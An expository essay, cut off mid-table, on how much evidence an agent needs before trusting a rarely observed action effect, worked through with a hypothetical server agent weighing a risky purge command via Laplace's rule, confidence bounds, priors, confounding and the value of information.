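# When an agent should trust an effect it has observed only a few times

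## The question and its terms

People, animals and machines learn what their actions do by trying them and watching the result. Trials take time and some do damage, so a learner often has to base its plans on an effect it has seen only a few times. How much evidence it should have first is an old problem in the philosophy of induction, the study of inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. It is also a practical problem for engineers who now let software act on live computer systems with little supervision.

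Suppose an agent maintains a company's servers. It has run a purge command three times, always on test machines, and each time the command cleared the temporary files and left the stored data intact. Now the disk is filling up on the production server, which customers use. Running the command there would save one hour of sorting files by hand, but if the command destroyed the stored data, the company would lose 500 hours of work. The agent has only three successful test runs on which to base its decision.

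### Actions, effects and plans

An action is anything the agent can do that may change the world, such as running the purge command. An effect is a change that follows from an action under given conditions, and a condition is a fact that must hold beforehand for the effect to follow. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for keeping and testing an agent's rules about its surroundings. It represents a learned effect as *C* ∧ *A* ⇒ *Y*, meaning that when condition *C* holds, action *A* produces the observable consequence *Y*. In the purge example, *A* is running the command, and *Y* is that the temporary files are deleted and the stored data remain. Strictly, the data remaining is not a change, but the plan depends on it more than on anything else. *C* is hard to identify because thousands of facts were true of the test machines at each run, and the agent did not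 see which of them mattered.

An action model is the agent's record of what each action does and the conditions it needs. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) defines it formally as a tuple *M* = ⟨*F*, *A*, pre, eff⟩, where *F* is a set of facts that may be true or false, *A* is now the whole set of actions, and pre and eff assign to each action its preconditions and effects. Learning a model means finding one that is consistent with every demonstration, or recorded run. Often several models are consistent. For example, "purge spares stored data" fits the three test runs, and so does "purge spares stored data unless the configuration lists the data directory". *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) uses a separate symbol, *M*\*, for the real action model, whose preconditions and effects the learner does not know.

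A plan is a course of action that an agent picks because its action model predicts the plan will reach the goal. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Nau, 2025) describes planning as predicting what each action would do and searching through the predicted states. A wrong prediction about one action can therefore make any plan that includes that action fail, however good the search is.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines an agent as a system that perceives its environment, reasons about what to do, acts, observes the consequences, and repeats this loop until it reaches its goal or runs out of budget. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* adds a degree of autonomy and the use of tools to its definition. In a language-model agent, a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) chooses the actions, and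 tools such as a command line carry them out. Such an agent has expectations about purge commands before it has run one, because its training text contained manuals and complaints about them.

Reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and comes to favour the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. Some agents trained this way build an action model and plan with it, while others learn only which actions bring reward. Developers also train language models this way, so an agent can be both a language model and a reinforcement learner.

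A learned effect's support is the number of observations that agree with it. The purge command's learned effect has a support of three. An evidence threshold is the amount and kind of evidence an agent must have before a learned effect may guide a plan. The definition includes the kind of evidence because three agreeing runs can mislead in ways that a count cannot show.

### How three successes can mislead

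The simplest possibility is that the agent got three good runs by chance. The command may have a timing fault that destroys data on some runs but not others, in which case it doesn't reliably spare the data.

The agent may also have the wrong cause. Suppose an administrator had made the data disks on the test machines read-only. No command could have deleted anything from them, and the agent has attributed the result to the command when the disk settings caused it. In a chemical example from Wang and colleagues, a compound decomposes in the laboratory, and the cause could be the temperature, the length of heating or the vessel. One surprising result isn't enough to identify the cause, so their system may keep all three as rival hypotheses until later evidence distinguishes them.

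Scope is the range of objects and conditions over which the agent takes a learned effect to hold. The command may in fact leave stored data intact on every test machine and still delete it in production, because the production server is configured differently. Something similar happened with systemd-tmpfiles, a program on many Linux machines that began as a manager of temporary files. According to the systemd manual, it can now manage any kind of file, depending on its configuration files. Version 256 added a purge option. In June 2024, Rosbrook (2024) warned in *man*, a patch to the manual page, that the default configuration also covers /home, where users keep their own files. Linux Magazine's *Systemd Fixes Bug While Facing New Challenger in GNU Shepherd* reported that a user who ran the purge command incorrectly could lose everything in that directory. An agent that had tried the option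 on three test machines with no user files would have seen no loss.

The same tool's behavior also changed over time. In version 256.1, the developers altered the configuration format to make the accident less likely. According to the current systemd manual, the purge option deletes only specially marked entries and runs only if the user names a configuration file. So an agent's notes on the older version are wrong about the newer one. This change made the command safer, but a change that made it less safe would make a well-tested rule dangerous without altering the agent's record.

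Social scientists sort the weaknesses of experiments in a similar way. Bit by Bit's *Validity*, a section of a textbook on social research, recommends four types of validity as a checklist. Statistical conclusion validity corresponds roughly to the worry about chance. The Incidental Economist's *Methods* quotes a definition of internal validity as whether an observed association reflects a causal relationship, and of external validity as whether that relationship holds across other people, settings, treatments and measurements. These correspond to the worries about wrong cause and scope. Change over time is arguably a special case of scope, with a later date as the new setting. Construct validity concerns whether the operations in a study represent what the researcher means by them. For the server agent, this depends on what it checked. If it decided that the data were "intact" because the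 directory still had the same number of files, it may have had fewer than three successes.

Suppose the agent runs the command ten more times on the same test machines. If the timing fault strikes at random, each run is another chance for it to appear, so a long series without failures makes a frequent fault unlikely, to a degree that probability theory can determine. But the disks were read-only all ten times, so the data would have survived whatever the command did. The test machines are also no more like the production server than before, and ten runs on Monday give no information about an update that arrives on Tuesday. Under the formal definition of an action model, when effects are deterministic, repeating an identical demonstration rules out nothing, because every model that fitted the third run also fits the thirteenth. Even when effects are random, repetition helps only if the runs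 are separate draws. For example, a fault that occurs when the disk is nearly full will not appear in any number of runs on an empty one.

To reduce the other errors, the agent has to change something between runs. *CausGround* (2026), a planning system for agents that handle physical objects, compares executions of the same action from different starting states. If changing a fridge's colour doesn't change the outcome, the system does not record colour as a precondition. It also stores what is true of many objects separately from what is true of one particular fixture, which helps it track scope. For the purge command, the equivalent would be a run on a disposable machine with writable disks and a copy of the production configuration.

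An observation of this sort can count as an independent test, meaning one that could have contradicted the learned effect and that the agent did not produce by relying on it. A run on read-only disks does not qualify, because no outcome there could have counted against the command. Wang and colleagues also exclude the run that first suggested a rule, because forming a hypothesis is no evidence for it, and they exclude successes that came from following the rule. The second exclusion matters because an agent that trusts its purge rule will run the command wherever the rule predicts safety, and so will keep collecting agreement from the same easy cases. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) applies much the same standards to the lessons that a language-model agent draws from its own experience. Each lesson comes with a description of the outcomes that would support or contradict it. The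 agent fixes its prediction before it acts, and only episodes other than the one that produced the lesson count as evidence.

### False trust and excess caution

False trust is relying on an effect that is absent, unreliable or out of scope. Excess caution is declining to use an effect that is real and reliable. For the server agent, false trust can mean losing 500 hours, and excess caution means losing one hour each time the disk fills.

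Misplaced trust does more harm in an agent than in a chatbot. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes a chatbot's failure as typically informational, in that the user reads the answer, notices the mistake and discards it. An agent's failure changes something outside the conversation, often permanently, and later steps build on it. For example, if an agent wrongly assumes at step two that data survived a purge, it may run a nightly backup at step three that overwrites the last good copy with an empty directory.

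Excess caution is much harder to notice than a mistake that destroys a database, because people rarely see the hour that a safe command would have saved. An agent that declines to run the command also doesn't see the result that could correct its mistake, so the error can persist indefinitely.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Suppose an agent acts on any effect with a support of at least three, and its owner raises the requirement to five. On the same evidence, the agent now relies on fewer effects and no new ones. Dropping effects that were unreliable or out of scope reduces false trust, but dropping sound ones increases excess caution. Lowering the requirement reverses both changes. If all the dropped effects were bad, the stricter rule would reduce false trust without increasing excess caution, but the agent cannot know beforehand whether this is the case.

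Better evidence can reduce both errors at once. The systemd developers recommend a dry run before any purge, which prints the operations the program would perform without carrying them out. One dry run on the production server gives direct evidence about the configuration there, which ten more runs on test machines would not. It takes some time, and the agent has to trust that the output is accurate. Whether the dry run is worthwhile depends on the stakes, which is a matter for decision theory.

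Sometimes a single observation is enough. An agent that has just read a file doesn't need to read it again, because its plan depends on what the file contains now. The agent has to infer almost nothing about unseen cases, although another program might edit the file a minute later.

A single case can also support a very broad inference if background knowledge already implies that other cases will be alike. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton argues that facts about the subject matter justify such inferences, rather than any general rule about the number of instances. His main example is Marie Curie's work on radium chloride. She had separated only specks of it from tons of ore residue, yet she and Ernest Rutherford described the form of its crystals as a fact about the substance everywhere. They could generalize because chemists knew that samples of one salt share a crystal system.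 But crystals within a system take many shapes, so a chemist who finds that one crystal of table salt is a perfect cube will not conclude that all of them are. The same distinction seems to apply to servers. If the operating system refuses the purge command once because the agent lacks administrator rights, the agent can expect the same refusal next time, because operating systems enforce permissions uniformly. But what a purge deletes varies with the configuration, so three successes on similar machines are fairly weak evidence about the next one.

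### What each kind of evidence can answer

Probability theory gives the chance that the next run fails after three clean ones, given some starting belief about commands of this sort. It accounts for luck more easily than for a hidden cause or an unfamiliar server. Decision theory combines that chance with the hour and the 500 hours to determine whether to act, test further or decline. Both methods are arithmetic, and their results are only as reliable as the numbers used.

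Planning researchers have proved theorems about agents that use an action only where past runs support it. These theorems are certain to hold, but only in environments that satisfy their assumptions, and a production server may not. Reinforcement learning researchers also have proofs, and they have simulators in which they can let an agent fail thousands of times and count the failures. These experiments give good evidence about which rules for handling limited data work in simulation.

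How decision makers actually use a few observations is an empirical question. Experiments on people can show how they choose after small samples and in which direction they err. Experiments on language models can show whether a model gathers enough evidence before it acts, at least for the models and tasks tested. Tests of agent memory compare policies for keeping what an agent has learned, such as storing a lesson after one run or waiting until it recurs. Training studies help show whether an agent can be taught to recognise when it has enough evidence.

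Only the records of deployed systems come from real servers holding real data. They are hard to interpret because uneventful purges, unlike accidents, tend to go unreported. Without a count of those purges, nobody can calculate a failure rate.

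## Probability theory: what a few observations can show

Suppose that luck is the only thing that could mislead the server agent. That means every run of the purge command has the same unknown chance *p* of destroying the stored data, the production server behaves just like the test machines, and the runs are independent, so the result of one does not change the chances on the next. A real server may break all of these assumptions, but under them a little algebra is enough to work out what the agent can infer about *p* from three clean runs.

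### The failure rate after a clean record

An agent that knew nothing about purge commands might treat every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first run. These starting probabilities are its prior, and statisticians call a flat prior like this one uniform. If the true failure rate is *p*, three runs all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)³. That probability is 0.1% for a command that fails 90% of the time and 73% for one that fails 10% of the time. The agent should therefore weight each rate by the probability of three successes at that rate, which shifts its belief towards the low rates. The resulting probabilities are its posterior.

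Averaging (1 − *p*)ⁿ over the uniform prior gives 1/(*n* + 1) as the chance of *n* successes in a row. The same calculation gives 1/(*n* + 2) for *n* + 1 successes. Dividing the second result by the first gives (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) as the chance of another success after *n* successes, so the next run fails with probability 1/(*n* + 2). This is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1774. After three successful runs, the chance that the next one fails is 1/5, or 20%.

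The rule gives lower probabilities for long stretches of success. After *n* successes, the chance that the next *m* runs all succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), so the server agent has only an even chance of four more clean runs. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, quote the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who calculated that after 100 agreeing cases the odds are 1000 to 101 against the next 1000 all agreeing. The chance approaches zero as *m* grows, so an agent with a uniform prior is in effect certain from the start that any command will eventually fail, however many successes it sees.

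The agent can avoid choosing a prior by asking how high the failure rate could be before three clean runs would be unlikely. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this upper bound for small medical trials. Setting the probability of *n* clean runs, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, equal to 0.05 gives a failure rate *p* of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). If the true rate were above this bound, a clean record would turn up less than 5% of the time. The bound is 63% after 3 clean runs, 9.5% after 30 and 1% after 300. The "rule of three" approximates it as 3/*n*, which is close enough for more than about 30 runs but gives an uninformative 100% for three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in their own patients.

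The 63% is an upper bound on the failure rate, not the chance that the next run fails. The 95% describes the method, which over repeated use gives a bound at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. Laplace's rule does give a chance that the next run fails, 20%, but that figure depends on the uniform prior.

The agent should count towards *n* only the runs that it checked properly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were before drawing any conclusion from a count of zero.

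When some runs fail and others succeed, the agent can use an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. For independent runs, the observed failure frequency differs from the true rate by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2*n*ε²). Setting this bound equal to a tolerable error probability δ and solving for *n* gives *n* ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence, that is ln(40)/0.02 = 184.4, so the agent needs 185 trials. A record without failures requires far fewer, since 29 successes already put the upper bound below 10%. Hoeffding's inequality requires more mainly because it has to hold for every true rate, including rates near one half, where results vary most. Improving precision takes many more trials than raising confidence. Halving the error to 0.05 takes 738 trials, whereas raising the confidence to 99% at the original error takes only 265.

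Rare failures are difficult for all of these methods. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does the arithmetic for red-team tests, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour from an AI model. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure. If the rate is either one in a thousand or one in two thousand, 520 such trials multiply the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. Three such trials barely change those odds, which matters to an agent with 500 hours at stake.

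### How much the prior matters

The server agent knows something about purge commands. Suppose it is 90% sure that this one is always safe, and holds a uniform prior over the command's failure rate for the remaining 10%. Three clean runs are certain if the command is always safe, and have a probability of 1/4 under the uniform prior. The posterior probability that the command is always safe is therefore 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 1/4), or 97.3%. The other possibility has a probability of 2.7% and gives the next run a 20% chance of failing, so the overall chance of failure is 0.54%. After *n* clean runs, the chance that the next one fails is 0.1/((*n* + 2)(0.9(*n* + 1) + 0.1)).

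The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a mixed prior of this kind in 1932. Wagenmakers and colleagues correct a slip in his formula and show that if the agent starts out 50% sure, the chance of failure is 1/(*n* + 2)², or 4% after three runs.

| Clean runs | Next run fails: uniform prior | Next run fails: 50% sure of "always safe" | Next run fails: 90% sure of "always safe" | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
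|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 5% | 100% |
| 1 | 33% | 11% | 1.8% | 95% |
| 3 | 20% | 4% | 0.54% | 63% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 0.69% | 0.083% | 26% |
| 30 | 3.1% | 0.098% | 0.011% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.33% | 0.0011% | 0.00012% | 1.0% |

The observations are the same across each row. After three runs, the estimated chance of failure differs by a factor of 37 between the uniform prior and the 90% prior. The three runs reduced that estimate by a factor of 2.5 under the uniform prior and about 9 under the 90% prior. With so little data, the estimate depends mostly on what the agent believed beforehand.

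A failure also changes the confident agent's estimate more. One destroyed database rules out "always safe" and leaves only the uniform prior. If the fourth run fails, the agent's estimated chance that the fifth will fail rises from 0.54% to 33%.

### When an agent has earned a confident prior

De Morgan treated Laplace's figures as minimum values that other knowledge could raise. He argued that if people already believe uniform laws govern a class of events, the first instance of a new case can count for as much as many instances would without that belief. Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's essay on probability in 1763, considered the opposite situation, in which the object is unfamiliar. He argued that the first experiment on it would show only that the event can happen, and that there would be no reason to expect regularity until it happened again.

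Software is closer to De Morgan's case than to Price's. A deterministic program does the same thing every time it starts from the same inputs and state, so "always safe" is a realistic hypothesis and should have some probability of its own. But the state includes the configuration, the contents of the disk and the timing of other programs. If those vary from run to run, the failure rate is the share of states that trigger the fault, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

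An agent can also gain confidence from knowing the mechanism or from experience with similar actions. If it has read the purge script and can see that the script deletes files in only one directory, it has grounds for confidence beyond what any number of test runs would give. If 180 of 200 comparable commands never lost data in years of use, the 90% is an observed frequency rather than a guess. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) lists much the same grounds for safety-critical software such as the protection systems of nuclear plants: long successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of the code, and the quality of the development process.

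Statisticians disagree about how to draw conclusions from little evidence. They have several "noninformative" priors for expressing ignorance, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that these give very different results when no failures have been observed. After ten trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit for the failure rate ranges from almost zero to 24%, depending on the prior. All of these priors also put half their probability on failure rates above 50%, which is implausible for a new drug.

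Winkler and colleagues would rather use everything known. In one of their examples, a standard contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old rate. They start from a prior centred on the old rate and estimate the next patient's risk at 0.022%.

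They also argue that caution can backfire by making a serious problem look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no positives. Using the conservative rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using a prior that drew on expert advice gave 5.3%.

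Salako and Muhammad instead have the assessor state only the beliefs that the evidence supports, consider every prior that fits those beliefs, and use the one with the worst result. For the server agent, this method would keep the 90% and assume nothing about the other 10%. The worst case puts all of that 10% on a failure rate of about one in four, which is high enough to do harm and low enough to produce three clean runs fairly often. The chance of failure is then 1.1% instead of 0.54%.

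So the cautious method only doubles the estimate, as long as both sides accept the 90%. Dropping the 90% multiplies the estimate by 37, so that is the number worth debating. The two camps also disagree less than they appear to, because Salako and Muhammad themselves describe conservatism as relative, since a prior that is cautious for one question may not be for another. In the purge decision, the cautious direction is at least clear, and erring in that direction means being too cautious.

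### Plans with many steps

A plan usually needs several effects to hold at once. Suppose it uses ten different commands, each of which has been run three times and worked every time. Laplace's rule gives each command an 80% chance of working next time, so if they fail independently, all ten work with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Under the 90% prior, the same plan succeeds 95% of the time. An agent with a uniform prior would need to see each command work 194 times without a failure to reach 95%.

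Using one command ten times is less risky than using ten commands once each, because the ten uses share a single unknown failure rate. If a command has succeeded three times, the chance that its next ten uses all succeed is 4/14, or 29%.

Multiplying upper bounds errs in the other direction. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several rule-of-three figures compounds the pessimism beyond the stated 5%. If a plan uses ten commands with 30 clean runs each, the combined bounds imply that it fails 63% of the time. That would require all ten commands to have failure rates at their upper bounds. Under the uniform prior, the plan's failure probability is 27%.

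*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the independent-steps formula to language-model agents and shows that an agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete fewer than half of its 69-step tasks without an error. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) is more hopeful, concluding that small gains in step accuracy greatly increase the length of the tasks an agent can complete. At 99.5% per step, for instance, the length at which an agent completes half its tasks without an error rises from 69 steps to about 138. Both papers add that real agents depart from the formula, since they sometimes correct their mistakes and their accuracy varies.

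*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks, in which the agent sends requests to simulated web services. On the longest chains, the pass rate was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the pass rates for the separate subtasks. Part of this gap may come from the grading, which checks only the final result and the earlier steps that later ones depend on. Successful runs on the 20-subtask chains took a median of 14 calls, so agents could evidently skip some of the work.

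The formula should work better when every step has to succeed and no step can be repeated. An agent that deletes a database can't recover by trying again, as it can after a failed web request.

### Many actions, few trials each

An agent that tries many actions a few times each will find some that look reliable only by chance. Suppose it tries 100 commands three times each, not knowing that 20 of them always work and the other 80 work half the time. The 20 reliable commands will all have perfect records, and so will about 10 of the others, because a command that works half the time has a one in eight chance of succeeding three times in a row. About a third of the commands with perfect records are therefore unreliable. If the agent picks one of these 30 commands at random, its next use has about a 17% chance of failing.

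Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* reproduces an illustration by James Smith and Robert Winkler in which three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks the option with that estimate should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated, on average.

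*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out the same effect for language-model systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the ones that score well. If a change does harm of size *e* and the measurement noise is the same size, the change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases the measurement overstates its value by 1.53*e* on average, so the system records a harmful change as a gain of about half of *e*.

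Searching over plans makes the problem worse, because picking the plan with the best prediction favours actions whose effects the agent has overestimated. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the model is accurate on past data, past treatments were assigned at random and the analysts tested on separate samples. Yet none of the benefit the model predicts for the best-looking treatment is real, because the optimiser has picked a treatment from a region with very little data.

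If the agent knew that 20 of the commands were sound and 80 were unreliable, it could use that mix as its prior. It would then estimate a 17% chance of failure for any command with three clean runs, however many others it had tried. If it doesn't know the mix, it can run each of the 30 commands with clean records three more times. The 20 sound commands will still have perfect records, but only one or two of the others will, so about 94% of the commands that remain will be sound. The agent should judge each command on the new runs, because it used the old ones to select the command.

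### Wrong causes

Suppose the purge destroys data whenever the disk is nearly full, which it is all day on one day in five. The chance that three runs on three separate days all succeed is 51%. If all three runs are on the same day, the chance rises to 80%, and it would still be 80% for 300 runs that day.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that if an assessor starts with too little confidence in a piece of software, a growing series of clean tests can eventually lower the confidence the assessor can justify. Roughly, a long clean series is also what one would expect from software whose failures come in clusters, so an assessor who can't rule out clustering has to take it more seriously as the series gets longer.

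Confounding is a different problem that occurs when a third factor affects both whether someone takes an action and what happens afterwards. For example, the server agent might find a log of 200 machines showing that careful administrators ran the purge mostly on machines with read-only data disks.

| Data disks | Data intact after a purge | Data intact without a purge |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 |
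| Writable | 1 of 10 | 81 of 90 |
| All machines | 91 of 100 | 91 of 100 |

The purge reduces the survival rate on writable disks from 90% to 10%, but an agent that looked only at the totals would conclude that it makes no difference. A longer log wouldn't help, because with 20,000 machines in the same proportions both totals would still be 91%. To see the effect, the agent has to suspect that the type of disk matters and separate the machines by type.

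The agent's own three runs were even more one-sided if they were all on read-only disks. Suppose the agent thinks the purge is equally likely to be harmless, in which case data on a writable disk survive it 90% of the time, or destructive, in which case they survive 10% of the time. On a read-only disk the data are certain to survive under both hypotheses, so each clean run multiplies the odds by 1, and the agent should still be at 50:50 after 3 runs or 3,000. If it then runs the command once on a writable disk and the data survive, the odds that the purge is harmless rise by a factor of 0.9/0.1, or nine, and the agent can be 90% sure that it is.

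Kaur uses the same two rates to compare ways of testing AI models. One trial that separates the hypotheses this sharply provides about as much evidence as 4,400 ordinary test prompts used to determine whether a model produces harmful output once in a thousand prompts or once in two thousand.

Adding a control would improve the test. Writable machines in the log lost data one time in ten without any purge, so if the data disappear after a single run, the agent can't be sure that the purge was responsible. It could prepare two identical disposable machines, toss a coin to decide which one to purge, and compare them afterwards. The coin toss prevents hidden differences between the machines from influencing which one the agent purges. The comparison still covers only the conditions on those two machines.

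### From test machines to production

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that counting the cases that fit an effect cannot settle how far it extends. He invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. These emeralds therefore support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but if the second claim is true, every emerald first examined after that date will be blue.

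The purge command has the same problem. A command is "test-safe" if it spares stored data on test machines and deletes it everywhere else. Three clean runs on test machines support "the purge is test-safe" and "the purge is safe" equally well. Most people would find the test-safe hypothesis contrived, but their reason for rejecting it has to come from what they know about computers.

Goodman also suggested that such knowledge might come from earlier observations of similar things. Suppose someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that each holds either only black marbles or only white ones. One black marble from another bag in the stack is then good evidence that all the marbles in that bag are black. The person has learned what Goodman called an overhypothesis, in this case that every bag in the stack is uniform in colour.

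Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) formalised this in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*. Their model is hierarchical because it learns at two levels: the mix of colours in each bag, and how much colours vary within bags in general, which is represented by a number α. When α is small, each bag is nearly all one colour, and when α is large, each bag has a mix similar to that of the whole stack. If black and white are equally common overall, the chance that the next marble is black after *n* black ones in a row is (*n* + α/2)/(*n* + α). With α = 2, this is Laplace's rule. With α = 0.1, the next marble has a 95% chance of being black after a single black one. With α = 10, that chance is 55%, and it rises to only 62% after three black marbles.

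The learner works out α from earlier bags. Kemp and colleagues replaced the bags with tribes and gave the model 20 members from each of 20 tribes. Skin colour was uniform within every tribe, and obesity varied. For skin colour, one member of a new tribe was then almost as informative as 20, while for obesity the model generalised only after many members. People who heard about a single member of an imaginary tribe made the same distinction. A simpler Bayesian model with a fixed α learned nothing about a new bag from the earlier ones.

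For the server agent, the commands correspond to the bags and the machines to the marbles. From its logs it could learn that α is small for permission refusals and large for deletions, so it would not need to be told the background facts that Norton's argument relies on. It can also learn them fairly quickly, because every command it has run, even if only a few times, adds to the estimate of α. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) calls this advantage the "blessing of abstraction".

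This assumes that the new bag comes from the same stack. If the agent has run its commands only on test machines, it can learn how much test machines differ from one another, but its estimate of α could be small even if production servers are unlike any of them. To learn how well effects carry over from test machines to production, it needs a record of commands that it or someone else has run in both places.

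## Decision theory: how stakes and testing costs set the threshold

To decide whether to run the next purge, the server agent needs to know how likely the purge is to fail and how much time a failure would lose. A 5% chance of failure is trivial if a failure loses an hour, but not if it loses 500.

### The break-even failure rate

Let *G* be the gain if the purge works and *L* the loss if it destroys the data, both measured against not running the command. If the chance of failure is *q*, running the command is worth (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL* on average. This equals zero when *q* = *G*/(*G* + *L*), the break-even failure rate. An agent that wants the best average result should run the command only if it thinks the chance of failure is below that rate. If the gain is one hour and the loss is 500 hours, the break-even rate is 1/501, or about 0.2%.

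After three clean runs, an agent with a uniform prior puts the chance of failure at 20%, which is a hundred times too high, and it needs 499 clean runs in total to reach break-even. The agent that began 90% sure the command is always safe puts the chance at 0.54% after the same three runs and needs six in total. The table gives the number of clean runs required for other losses, with the gain fixed at one hour.

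| Loss if the purge fails | Break-even failure rate | Clean runs: uniform prior | Clean runs: 50% sure of "always safe" | Clean runs: 90% sure of "always safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 17% | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 hours | 2.0% | 49 | 6 | 1 |
| 500 hours | 0.20% | 499 | 21 | 6 |
| 5,000 hours | 0.020% | 4,999 | 69 | 23 |

The number of runs grows in proportion to the loss under the uniform prior, but only roughly with the square root of the loss under the other two. This is because, under those two, each clean run makes "always safe" more likely and also lowers the failure rate the agent expects if the command isn't always safe. A fixed rule such as "trust a command after five successes" would be too strict in some of these cases and far too lax in others.

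The agent can also lower the stakes by first making a backup that it can restore in five hours. This moves it from the third row to the first, where three clean runs are almost enough even under the uniform prior. But if restoring fails one time in ten and the data are then gone, the average loss is 54.5 hours and the break-even rate drops to 1.8%.

### What another test is worth

The agent with the 90% prior needs three more clean runs to reach break-even. Whether it should keep testing depends on the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after another observation instead of now. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, set out the theory in a 1966 paper. For someone who cares only about the average result, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives the usual definition, the expected monetary benefit of learning an uncertain outcome before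 choosing.

To calculate the value of a test, the agent first finds the best it can do without one. Running the purge would be worth 0.9946 × 1 − 0.0054 × 500, or about −1.7 hours, so its best choice is to decline, which is worth zero. For each possible test result, the agent then works out how likely the result is, what it would do next, and what that choice would be worth. The value of the test is the average of those worths, weighted by probability, minus the zero it gets by declining now.

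One more test is worth nothing by this calculation, because the agent would decline whatever the result. Even after a pass, the chance of failure is still 0.36%, which is above break-even. Two tests are also worth nothing, and three are worth only 0.02 hours because passing all three barely brings the chance of failure to break-even. But there is a 97.8% chance that 17 further tests would all pass, which would lower the chance of failure to 0.024% and make running the purge worth 0.88 hours. The batch is therefore worth 0.978 × 0.88 = 0.86 hours. An agent that considered only the value of the next test would never start this worthwhile series.

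These figures leave out the time spent testing. If each test takes 0.01 hours, 17 tests take 0.17 hours and leave a net gain of 0.69 hours, the most any batch size gives. If each test takes 0.1 hours, 17 tests take 1.7 hours, twice what they are worth, and no smaller batch gives a net gain either. Even perfect knowledge of the failure rate would be worth only 0.97 hours, since the agent can't gain more than the hour it hopes to save.

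How much testing is worthwhile also depends on how often the agent will use the command. If the disk will fill ten times and the agent gives up the command after any failure, 17 passed tests followed by ten uses are worth 8.9 hours on average, far more than the 1.7 hours the tests take. With only two uses ahead, a batch of ten tests is worth about 1.5 hours and takes one hour. So an agent should test a command it expects to use every week more thoroughly than one it will use only once, even if the stakes of each use are the same.

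These calculations assume that only luck can mislead the agent. The forum discussion *value of information four examples* points out that such calculations depend on a "small world", meaning a model that is complete and unbiased. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the production server differs from the test machines in some way that makes the purge destructive. Then the chance of failure can't fall below 1%, five times the break-even rate, however many runs on test machines succeed. A single test that would expose such a difference nine times out of ten reduces that 1% to about 0.1% if it finds none.

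### Choosing which test to run

In 1956, the British statistician Lindley proposed a way to measure how much information an experiment provides. He intended it for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, he later made it part of a general theory of Bayesian experimental design, in which the experimenter picks the test with the highest expected value before seeing any result.

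The measure uses entropy, a number for how uncertain someone is. Choosing between two equally likely explanations involves one bit of entropy, and certainty involves none. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) describes the procedure: start with prior probabilities for the explanations, simulate the results a test might have under each, and work out how far each result would reduce the entropy. The average reduction is the expected information gain,

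EIG(ξ) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | *y*, ξ)],

where ξ is the test, *y* its result, θ the unknown explanation and H the entropy. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) reaches the same quantity from forecasting. It is the amount by which the test should improve a forecast of θ, if the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability given to the truth.

Suppose the server agent has three explanations left for its clean runs. It assigns a 90% probability to the purge being safe everywhere, 8% to the purge deleting data under the production configuration, and 2% to it deleting data when the disk is nearly full. The production server has that configuration and a nearly full disk, and the test machines have had neither. For simplicity, each explanation fully determines the result of each test.

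| Test | Chance that data disappear | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the old run | 0% | 0 bits |
| Old configuration, nearly full disk | 2% | 0.14 bits |
| Production configuration, half-empty disk | 8% | 0.40 bits |
| Production configuration, nearly full disk | 10% | 0.47 bits |

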